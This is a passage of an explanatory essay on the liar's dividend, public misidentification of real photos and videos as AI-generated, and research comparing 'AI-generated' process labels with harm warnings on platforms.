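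A newer experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) did find a liar's dividend for video. People rated a politician's leadership ability higher when the politician falsely called the video a deepfake than when the politician apologised. The earlier result compared deepfake claims with silence, so the two findings are compatible. An apology confirms that the event happened, so apologising may have lowered support without the deepfake claim raising it.

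These experiments used text and video, so they don't show how well the tactic works against a still photograph. They also ran within a single survey, whereas a real scandal may last for weeks, which gives reporters time to find the original file or other witnesses. In one of the five earlier experiments, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the small gain in support.

Defendants have tried the same tactic in court. Guy Reffitt was charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021, and his lawyer argued that the evidence against him might be AI-generated, according to Wikipedia's *Liar's dividend*. A jury convicted him in 2022.

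People can also disbelieve genuine recordings when nobody is trying to escape blame. During the Iran war in 2026, people wrongly identified real videos as AI-generated, including one from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, according to another version of the article *Liar's dividend*. The New York Times reported that March that he had posted a "proof of life" video. The doubt hurt Netanyahu, even though his recording was real.

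### Warnings and general distrust

General warnings about fakes seem to do little to make people more accurate. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. Fact-checks of specific videos made people less likely to believe them but didn't repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. That damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

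A deepfake may still influence people who believe a specific warning about it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), a deepfake video influenced even people who accepted that it was fake, though the researchers couldn't rule out that their framing of the task explained the result. This evidence comes from video, which may leave a stronger impression than a still image.

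Warnings don't always make people more suspicious of everything. In the April 2025 survey, people who saw labels were no more likely overall to call claims false, but their doubt shifted toward true claims with generated images. The intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues trained also didn't become more suspicious of real photographs.

Polls on deepfakes mostly measure how worried people are. Wikipedia's article cites a YouGov poll in which 85% of respondents were concerned about the spread of misleading deepfakes. This figure is weak evidence about trust in images, because a person can be very worried about fakes and still trust the photograph on a newspaper's front page.

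In a survey experiment, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many people who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Some of them may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. Labels reduced the difference slightly but did little to correct people's mistakes about where the picture came from.

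Newspapers therefore can't protect themselves simply by refusing to use AI images. An editor who publishes a genuine photograph of the bombed ward may also need to show readers who took it, when and where.

### What the label should say

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, argue that a label's design should depend on its goal. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how someone made the image. A harm label warns that the image could mislead people.

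The best argument for process labels is that platforms can apply them to billions of images, because software can read a watermark or signed metadata without determining whether the event shown took place. Process labels also keep platforms out of disputes about truth, which appeals to lawmakers who don't want companies to judge political content. In the December experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, people also found the label "AI-generated" much more helpful than "misleading" for understanding how the image was made.

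Labels that describe how an image was made often leave out what viewers need to know. An "AI-generated" label can make viewers doubt an honest illustration of a real attack, while a genuine photograph captioned with the wrong war gets no label. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should show people whether a change matters to them, instead of just describing the technical change.

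A harm label addresses that problem directly, because it can cover both a generated picture and a misused photograph without marking harmless art. In the October experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI also reduced people's willingness to share misleading posts. But someone has to establish the facts first, which takes time, and a false picture of an attack can spread within minutes. Many people will also reject a platform's verdict on a political dispute, and a mistaken verdict could discredit true reporting.

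The evidence on belief doesn't clearly favour either process labels, which tell people how content was made, or labels warning that it is misleading. Pawelczyk and colleagues found almost identical effects for "AI-generated" and "misleading" labels, but the smaller text under their "misleading" label also said that the post contained AI-generated media. The study therefore compared a process label with a combination of the two kinds.

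It makes sense for most platforms to apply process labels automatically and add a harm warning once a person has checked the claim. The process label should make clear that it applies only to the picture. "AI-generated image; we haven't checked the claim" would be more accurate than a bare "AI-generated". If the picture shows an attack that the platform or publisher knows happened, "AI illustration of a confirmed attack" would be better still.
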